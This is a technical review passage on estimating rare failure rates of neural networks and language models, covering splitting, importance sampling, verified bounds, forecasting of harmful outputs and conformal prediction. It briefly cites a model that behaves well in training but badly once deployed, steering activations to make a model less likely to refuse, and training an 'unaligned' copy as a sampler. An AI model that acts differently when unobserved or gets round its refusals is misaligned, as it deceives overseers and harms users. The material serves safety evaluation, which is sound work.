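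The two methods agreed closely where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. In theory, keeping a larger share of the inputs at each stage should reduce the variance, but shares of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer failures. A share of 0.1 worked better and needed fewer stages.

The next tests used images. The researchers limited how much each pixel of a test image could change, which defined a box of possible images around it, and estimated the share of the box that a network misclassifies. They then shrank the box to make failures rarer. On handwritten digits (MNIST), with 784 inputs, 250 moves per stage gave acceptably accurate estimates and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have about four times as many inputs and needed more moves, up to 2,000. Each estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty minutes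 for 5 × 10^9 plain samples.

The largest network had about two million parameters and classified CIFAR-100 photographs into a hundred classes. Memory limited the sample to 300 copies, so each share of 0.1 had a relative error of at least 17%. A single run could therefore establish little more than the order of magnitude of p. The results took five to fifteen minutes to compute and agreed with those from five million plain samples, which took an hour.

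These comparisons support the method only for failures common enough to check by plain sampling. For rarer failures in images, the evidence is that the estimates stopped changing as the number of moves increased. This is reassuring about the failure regions the copies reached, but it can't rule out regions they missed.

Webb and colleagues also tracked how often a digit classifier failed during training meant to make it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. A yes-or-no verifier would have had difficulty detecting this reversal, and the one they used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

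A successful run also produces many failing inputs, which developers can examine or use for further training. Each one is a valid counterexample even if the estimate of p is inaccurate.

### What an estimate can miss

Splitting is unbiased if the score varies continuously and the copies at every stage are perfect samples of the inputs above the level. In practice, the copies are imperfect because they start from the survivors of the previous stage and make a limited number of moves. A more serious problem is that, even with perfect samples, an estimate can be correct on average but too low in almost every run.

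Suppose that a network has two failure regions. The first has a probability of 3 × 10^−8, and the scores rise gradually towards it. The second has a probability of 10^−6, but it is surrounded by low-scoring inputs that the moves are too short to cross. The 10,000 initial draws have a 1% chance of including an input from the second region. In the 99% of runs that miss it, the copies all move towards the first region, and the estimate is about thirty times too low. In the remaining 1%, the single failing input is kept and copied at every stage until its copies dominate the sample, and the estimate is about 10^−4, a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over all runs, although almost every individual estimate is far from it.

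Repeating the procedure may not reveal the problem. In this example, thirty independent runs have a 74% chance of all missing the second region, in which case they would agree closely. Plain sampling with the same computation as one run (7 × 10^7 draws) would find about 70 failures there. A tester who uses splitting should therefore also run a large plain sample, which detects any failure region of moderate size wherever it lies.

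An estimate of zero is not proof either. It means that the copies had found no violation when the running estimate fell below the threshold, which was e^−250 (about 10^−109) in the training experiment. The true p could still be far larger than this, since the copies may have missed an isolated region of violations.

For the same reason, splitting cannot replace the 24 million unanimous votes that a smoothing certificate with a radius of 5σ requires. The certificate needs a bound with a known chance of error, but splitting gives only an estimate.

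### What a guarantee requires

No method can guarantee a small failure probability for every possible network by running it on only a few inputs. Suppose a method runs a network on n inputs, finds no failures and certifies that p ≤ ε. The input set can be divided into about 1/ε cells, each with a probability just above ε, and the n runs visit at most n of them. A second network that fails throughout one unvisited cell, and behaves identically elsewhere, would give the same results and receive a false certificate. If the bad cell is chosen at random, the method misses it with probability at least about 1 − nε. Keeping the error probability δ small therefore takes close to 1/ε runs, however the method selects its inputs. The zero-failure test needs about 6.9/ε runs for δ = 0.001, so the possible improvement is modest. A guarantee that needs far fewer runs has to assume something about the network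 or examine its internal structure.

#### Bounds for importance sampling

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that assumes nothing about the system under test. They draw a share α of the inputs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary input distribution. This mixture prevents any weight from exceeding W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − δ,

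p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound is valid for any sample size, not only in the limit of large samples.

They tested it on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million simulations and δ set to one in a million, their bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. The property depends only on the variables related to height, and the failure region they learned had two dimensions, so this test is easier than one in which all 12 variables matter.

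A failure rate above 1% is also not rare, and the bound needs many simulations to certify much lower rates. For δ = 0.001, the last term alone is at least 17.7/n, while n passing tests without importance sampling give a bound of 6.9/n. To certify a rate of one in a billion, the new bound would need more than 17 billion simulations, even with a perfect choice of region.

*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, by Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), obtains much better results from stronger assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian, most of the failure probability must lie near one most likely failing input, and the boundary of the failure region must be smooth there. The proposal distribution covers both sides of a quadratic approximation to this boundary, so it can draw any failing input. In the ideal case, with half the draws on each side, a hundred draws give an error of 10%,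 however small p is. Otherwise, the error bound grows only polynomially with dimension.

These assumptions are hard to verify for a neural network. The failure boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. Finding the most likely failing input is also difficult, since a method that always found it could determine whether a counterexample lies within any given distance. Wang, Katsevich and Tong also leave some constants in the bound unspecified, so a tester cannot use it to calculate a certified limit on p.

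#### Bounds for splitting

Splitting would come with a confidence bound if every copy were an independent draw from above the current level. In a version that discards only the lowest-scoring input at each step and replaces it with such a draw, the number of discards before all N inputs violate the property follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For p = 3 × 10^−8 and N = 10,000, the mean is about 173,000 and the standard deviation about 416. A tester who counts the discards can calculate an upper bound on p with 99.9% confidence, typically about 14% above the estimate. In practice, however, the replacements come from Markov chains, and testers usually can't prove that a chain has run long enough. The theorem of Cérou and Guyader allows for Markov chain moves, but it describes the error only as N goes to infinity.

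Wang, Dong and colleagues prove a bound for finite samples under a weaker assumption, that each stage's share is not too high on average, given the earlier stages. The ratio of the running estimate to the true probability is then a supermartingale, a random process that does not increase on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a process ever becomes large, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true value. This holds even if the tester decides when to stop after seeing the results.

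A safety case needs protection against underestimating p, but this theorem only protects against overestimating it. With δ = 0.05, it implies that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate but gives no upper bound. The theorem holds even for a run that misses an isolated failure region or an algorithm that always returns zero.

*SCARCE* introduces a learned score for systems that have no natural one, such as chatbots. A network converts each input into a short list of features, and the score measures how close these features are to those of known failures. On misclassified handwritten digits, the method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional splitting with tuned settings, which consistently overestimated the failure rate.

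#### Guaranteed ranges from partitioning

A verifier that examines the network's internal structure can give upper and lower bounds on p with no chance δ of error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses a formal verifier, CROWN, to look for boxes in which every input is safe or every input is unsafe. For Gaussian inputs, a simple formula gives the probability of each box. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on p, and one minus the total for the safe boxes is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

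The method repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box. It draws random inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and uses them to choose where to cut. An unlucky sample can lead to inefficient cuts and a wider range, but it cannot make the range wrong.

On nine of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took from 47 seconds to about six and a half minutes to compute. For one network, Li and colleagues proved that the failure probability lies between 2.8% and 7.7%, so failures are common. For another, it lies between 0 and 1.5%, which leaves open whether the network ever fails. Simply halving each box along its longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine.

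For rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. This is partly because the method stopped splitting a box once its probability was below one in a thousand, and many small undecided boxes can add up to a large probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required still grows exponentially with dimension in the worst case. Halving every coordinate once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, 512 for nine and about 10^236 for an image of a handwritten digit.

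None of these guarantees provides an upper limit near 10^−8 for a network with hundreds of inputs. The methods that handled the largest inputs have the weakest guarantees.

| Method | What it guarantees about p | Input dimension tested | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, Webb and colleagues | Only that failures exist, if it finds any | 3,072 | None |
| Splitting with a learned score, Wang, Dong and colleagues | A lower limit, with chosen confidence | 784, for digits | No upward bias at any stage |
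| Importance sampling with capped weights, Dietrich and colleagues | An upper limit, with chosen confidence | 12 | Enough runs, in proportion to 1/p |
| Partitioning, Li and colleagues | A lower and an upper limit, with certainty | 9 | Gaussian inputs and a sound verifier |

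## Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-billion output is likely to appear daily. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies such outputs through a simpler problem that researchers can check by brute force.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. Let zᵢ(x) be the logit of token i after input x. Given a formal distribution over input sequences and a target token t, the task is to estimate

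p = P(zₜ(X) > zᵢ(X) for every other token i).

The target token stands in for an unwanted output. One of the dangers Wu and Hilton have in mind is a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be in training and badly once people deploy it. A tester could choose an input distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. That probability could be tiny even for a dangerous model, so the estimation method has to work for probabilities far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

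### Why text is harder than images

Splitting works on images because a small change to a pixel usually changes the violation score only slightly, so the copies can approach a failure gradually. Text has no equally small changes because there is no input halfway between two tokens, and replacing a token can change the score abruptly. The gradient still indicates which replacements might help, but it describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one.

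Searches therefore often find no trigger (an input that produces the target token). The estimate is then zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Sometimes a trigger is practically impossible to find even though its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is computationally infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for the probability of that result. This suggests estimating p from the model's internal behaviour, without looking for triggers.

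### Two searches and a shortcut

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over inputs. The simpler one, ITGIS, draws each token independently, favouring those that raise the target's logit on average, according to the gradient. It therefore cannot represent interactions between tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, changing individual tokens' probabilities captures little of the pattern.

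The other sampler, MHIS, scores whole sequences. If h(x) is the probability of x under the input distribution, MHIS aims to draw sequences with probability proportional to

h(x) · exp(zₜ(x)/T),

where a smaller T favours high logits more strongly. It does so by a random walk that replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to propose replacements.

Their third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not search for triggers. Just before its final step, each of the models they studied has reduced the input to 512 numbers, called activations, and a fixed matrix converts these into logits. QLD works as follows:

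1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they have equal variances and no correlations.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would produce the target token. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that produce the target token.

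With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The program doesn't have to try them all, because the values of a that work with a given b form a single interval. Once it has sorted the values of a, it can quickly count how many fall in that interval.

The combinations represent real inputs only if a and b are independent. Step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker. Suppose the target token appears exactly when a and b are both unusually large, and that each is large on one input in 30,000. If they are independent, p is about 10^−9. If they are always large together, p is one in 30,000, and if they never are, p is zero. QLD would return about 10^−9 in all three cases. Making a and b uncorrelated does little to rule out the last two, because such rare coincidences have little effect on the correlation.

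QLD's gain in efficiency also depends on how much each of the two parts contributes to the rare output. If they contribute equally, about 1/√p samples are enough, or about 32,000 for p = 10^−9. If only a matters, the recombined vectors add no information and QLD needs about 1/p samples, as many as plain sampling.

### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, computer code, English words and Spanish text. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, a few of them fixed and the rest drawn independently. For most combinations of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They measured the reference probabilities with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) model runs and allowed each estimation method about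 2^16 (65,536) runs.

They scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4.

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average for every model. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. On the four-layer model, estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the best constant guess. Giving QLD many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than the samplers. An unequal split between a and b should matter less as the sample grows, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

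These results make the samplers look better than they would in practice. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities of other tokens, which replaces every zero with a sensible positive number. A tester would not have these reference probabilities, because they are what the method is supposed to estimate.

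### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of discrete text by applying splitting to the activations, which vary continuously. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The sample has 2,000 activation vectors, 40% of which survive each stage, and each copy of a survivor makes 900 moves. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 stages.

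The moves require a formula for how likely each activation vector is, and no exact one exists. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does, and scale it to fit 65,536 recorded activation vectors. This approach also assumes independence, in this case between the rescaled coordinates. Splitting then estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under the real inputs. Some of the vectors that splitting reaches may not correspond to any text.

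The choice of distribution can greatly affect accuracy. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the researchers' usual choice.

#### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu also propose a loss that needs no adjustment of the estimates:

∫ (t − p)/(t + c)^k dt, integrated from p to p̂.

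The small constant c keeps the loss finite when p̂ = 0. The exponent k controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At k = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low incurs about the same loss as one ten times too high, and a larger k penalizes underestimates more. With k = 2 and c = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A weight that depends on p makes the same relative error contribute about equally to the loss for rare and less rare tokens.

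The table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, in that order. Lower is better, but losses in different columns are not comparable.

| Method | Itakura–Saito loss after adjustment, Wu and Hilton | k = 1.5, no adjustment, Parulekar and Liu | k = 2, no adjustment, Parulekar and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37, 1.70, 1.92 | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
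| MHIS | 1.55, 1.65, 1.48 | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 1.70, 2.09, 2.16 | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Activation-space splitting | – | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, the two importance samplers rank last instead of first, because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a mistake in the published QLD program, which improved its results.

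Splitting has the lowest loss at k = 1.5, although it is nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At k = 2, QLD has clearly the lowest loss on all three models. The estimates are the same in both columns, so the ranking reverses entirely because of how the loss penalises underestimates. Splitting's estimates centre more closely on the true values, but some are far too low. QLD's are usually too high. Ignoring the small constant c, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand has a loss of 59 in either direction at k = 1.5. At k = 2, the loss is 992 if the estimate is too low and 5.9 if it is too high, so a few severe underestimates add more loss than a great many overestimates.

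A safety team that fears missing a dangerous behaviour may therefore prefer QLD, while one that must divide limited effort among many possible failures may prefer splitting. But QLD's tendency to overestimate has been observed only in these small models and has not been proved, so a team cannot treat its output as an upper bound.

Splitting's advantage is also limited to the rarer targets. For targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10^−7, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models even at k = 1.5. The comparison is noisy for the rarest targets, because a token with a probability of 10^−9 should appear only about four times in 2^32 runs, so the reference value itself has a relative error of about 48%. Splitting is also slow, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for QLD and 132 for MHIS.

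Here too, repeated runs can give similar but wrong estimates. Five runs on the same token typically differed by a quarter or less, while the errors varied between tokens by factors of about five to over a thousand.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, with probabilities based on the logits, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, r. The paper measures r for a small set of queries and uses these values to forecast the highest r in a much larger set.

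Jones and colleagues convert each r into a score, −ln(−ln r), and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score once the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

For example, suppose that one query in a hundred has an r above 10^−6, and one in a thousand has an r above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten in rarity, so one query in 100,000 should have an r above 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the one-in-a-thousand value were 3 × 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast would fall to 0.27%.

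Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

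The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment. They extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. A smaller test sampled answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would require extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as the longest test. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the measured ones.

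### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Several 2026 papers estimate r itself more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is needed. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers complied for 74.0% of them.

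One method uses importance sampling over answers. The proposal distribution is the same model with its activations shifted by a vector that makes it less likely to refuse. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 for a probability near 10^−4.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. This often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.0015. An r measured for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

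In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event and used the copy as the proposal distribution. They tested over 300 events with known reference probabilities, some as low as 10^−9, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability.

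*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses a random walk over complete answers, changing them a little at a time. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^−5, possibly because small changes rarely lead from ordinary answers to isolated groups of unusual ones.

Extrapolation can also run between models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that developers have made rarer by further training (fine-tuning). They compare the token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then shift them in the opposite direction until failures become common. In their main example, an 8-billion-parameter model must write code that compares passwords securely, and 124 of 1,024 answers failed after the shift. The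 logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in the strength of the shift, so they extend the line back to the fine-tuned model. They calculate its slope from the same 124 failures, as the average rate at which the failures' log-probabilities change with the strength of the shift.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates down to about 10^−5. Each estimate required up to about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a safety evaluation that found no instances of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. That result only bounds the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula.

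### Why none of these numbers is an upper limit

Capping the importance sampling weights gave an upper limit for the simulated quadrotor, but it does not help with long answers. Angell and colleagues can cap the weights by mixing the original model into the proposal at every token, but the cap then grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With equal shares of the two models, the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 2^100, or about 10^30, so the bound would be useless. The extrapolation methods give no useful bound either, since nothing guarantees that a linear trend continues beyond the data. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are "not certified bounds".

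As with smoothed vision-language models, the result also depends on the second model that judges the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured rate of harmful answers will be about 10^−4 even if the true rate is 10^−6, and better sampling won't correct this error.

The inputs are also much simpler than real prompts. Wu and Hilton's distributions draw tokens independently, while the words of a real prompt depend on one another. The unwanted output is also a single token, which a developer could easily filter out. The methods for fixed prompts handle complete answers but leave out the variation between prompts, which was very large in the rewording experiment. A failure rate for a deployed chatbot would have to average over both prompts and answers, and one for an agent would also have to average over the many steps of a task.

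## Conformal prediction: how a calibration set bounds future errors

Random testing and rare-event estimation measure how often a network fails. Conformal prediction instead changes the network's output to meet a failure rate chosen by the user. It replaces the single predicted label with a prediction set, a list of labels long enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A failure, or miss, is a set that omits the correct label, and coverage is the probability that the set includes it.

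Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to build on an existing prediction model without solving the prediction problem from scratch. The method needs held-out examples with correct labels, but no access to the network's internals.

### The procedure

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the following steps:

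1. Choose a conformal score that is high when a label fits an input badly. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the network gives to the label.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

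With n = 999 and a tolerated miss rate of ε = 0.1, k is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for "fox squirrel", 0.25 for "grey squirrel" and less than 0.15 for every other label gets a set of two labels. A clearer photograph might get one label. If no label reaches 0.15, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

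The same steps work when the network predicts a number. If the score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, the prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q, which has the same width for every input. Dividing the error by an estimate of the network's uncertainty at x gives wider intervals where that estimate is larger.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the unknown score of the new input's correct label with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 examples are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the lowest 900 of the 1,000 scores. This happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%.

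In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − ε and 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can raise it further but cannot bring it below 1 − ε.

When the calibration set is too small, k exceeds n, and the procedure has to return every possible label. To avoid this, the set needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples, so very low miss rates require very large calibration sets. A miss rate of 10% requires at least nine examples, and a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

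The argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so the network may be inaccurate or overconfident, and the data may have any distribution. However, the developer must fix the network and the score without looking at the calibration examples. A network trained on those examples will usually give them lower scores than new ones, which makes the threshold too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes a less obvious case as an exercise. A developer who calibrates two networks and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set loses the guarantee, because that choice also depends on the calibration data.

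#### What the input dimension changes

As in random testing, the input dimension does not affect the guarantee, because the proof uses only a single number from each calibration example. The dimension can still affect how useful the prediction sets are. If a network has learned little because its inputs are complicated and it had few training examples, correct labels often get high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

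In the extreme case where the scores are random noise, each label enters the set with a probability of about 90%, whether or not it is correct, so a classifier with 1,000 classes returns about 900 labels. These sets still have 90% coverage, but they are useless. For numerical predictions, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) shows that the intervals inherit the accuracy of a good underlying model under standard assumptions, and keep their coverage when those assumptions fail. Users should therefore check the size of the sets as well as the coverage, because only the size reveals a poor network.

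### Three meanings of "90%"

A 90% guarantee can apply on average over all possible calibration sets, to the one calibration set a developer has, or to a particular group of inputs. Conformal prediction controls the error rate to very different degrees in these three cases.

#### On average over calibration sets

The rank argument treats both the calibration set and the new input as random. If many developers each collected 999 examples, calibrated the same network and tested it on one new input, 90% of their prediction sets would contain the correct label. This is called marginal coverage, and for continuous scores it is within 1/(n + 1) of the target.

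#### For one calibration set

A developer usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every future input. If an unlucky calibration set gives a threshold that is too low, the miss rate stays too high for as long as that threshold is in use. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how much coverage varies between calibration sets. For independent examples and continuous scores, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With n = 999 and ε = 0.1, this is Beta(900, 100), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Most calibration sets of this size therefore give coverage between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

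With 99 examples, the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.03, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. This variation matters more at low miss rates. For a miss rate of one in a thousand, the minimum is 999 examples, and the threshold is the largest score. The average miss rate is exactly one in a thousand, but 37% of calibration sets give a higher one. The zero-failure test needs 6,905 examples for the same rate because it limits the chance of a false guarantee to 0.1%.

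A developer can get 99% confidence that the coverage is at least 90% by choosing a higher threshold. With 999 examples, the threshold would be about the 922nd smallest score instead of the 900th. This guarantee has an explicit error chance, δ = 0.01, and resembles the tolerance limits of random testing. It requires independent examples, whereas marginal coverage requires only exchangeable ones.

Another way to reduce the variation is to avoid splitting the data. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. For each new input, it tries each possible label in turn, adds the input with that label to the data, retrains the model and checks whether the label's score is unusually high. Retraining a large network for each of a thousand labels per photograph is impractical. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026)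 first rules out unlikely labels with a fast conformal predictor that has a miss rate of 0.5%, then applies the full method to the rest. The miss rates of the two steps add up to at most the total the user allows. The full method retrains only a simple classifier on top of a fixed image model, which adds about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph.

Their experiments showed more stable coverage than split conformal prediction, but theory does not guarantee this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a score for which full conformal prediction achieves the guaranteed coverage on average, but misses every future label on a fraction of possible datasets close to ε. The score is highly artificial, and they expect scores used in practice to behave better.

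#### For a group of inputs

Marginal coverage also allows misses to concentrate in one part of the population. For example, a road-sign classifier might receive 80% of its photographs in daytime and 20% at night. If its prediction sets contain the correct sign for 98% of daytime photographs and 58% of night photographs, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The 90% guarantee holds even though the correct sign is missing from 42% of the night sets.

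A larger calibration set brings the overall coverage closer to 90% but does not correct this imbalance, because the same threshold still applies to day and night. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a model has memorized the 90% of a population that it saw in training and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage if they contain the correct label for every memorized input, even if they miss it for every new one.

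The choice of score can reduce the imbalance. A score of one minus the network's probability for the correct label tends to give small sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that these sets contain the correct label too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones. They describe an alternative score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. Hard inputs, for which the network spreads its probability over many labels, then get larger sets. This works well only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, so the developer should also measure coverage separately by group and by set size.

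### Why no method can cover every input equally

Ideally, a method would have conditional coverage, meaning that for each input x, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, where the probability is taken only over the calibration data and the label of x. Vovk's 2012 paper and Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) showed that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs vary continuously.

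The proof changes the distribution too slightly for the calibration set to reveal the change. It starts with any photograph x and any label, such as "toaster", and constructs a second distribution that matches the real one except that one draw in a trillion produces exactly x, with "toaster" as its correct label. Every other draw has zero probability of producing x, so "toaster" is the correct label for x under the second distribution. A method with conditional coverage must therefore include "toaster" in the set for x at least 90% of the time.

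A calibration set of 999 examples has less than one chance in a billion of containing the altered photograph, so the method behaves almost identically under the real distribution and includes "toaster" there with almost 90% probability. Making the alteration rarer removes the remaining gap. Since the choice of photograph and label was arbitrary, every label must appear in the prediction set for every photograph at least 90% of the time. With 1,000 classes, the average prediction set has at least 900 labels, which is no better than random scores would give. For numerical predictions, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

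This holds even if the real distribution is simple and smooth, because the method must also work for distributions that are not. Only finitely many image files exist, so their distribution is not strictly continuous, but the argument still holds almost exactly if each file has a probability far below 1/n.

#### Covering every large group

One compromise is to require coverage only for groups above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this requirement for numerical predictions. If a user wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.5% of the population, which is at most 5% of the group.

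Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can give substantially shorter intervals on average than this crude solution. How much longer the intervals become depends on the distribution of errors. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, raising the overall coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the intervals 43% longer. For groups as small as 1%, the overall coverage has to be 99.95%, which makes the intervals 78% longer than at 95%. The increase would be larger if extreme errors were more common.

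The requirement is so demanding because it covers every possible group, even one made up of unrelated inputs that happen to be the ones the network gets wrong. Patients might care only about people similar to themselves. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider groups of all inputs within some distance of a central point, again with a minimum size.

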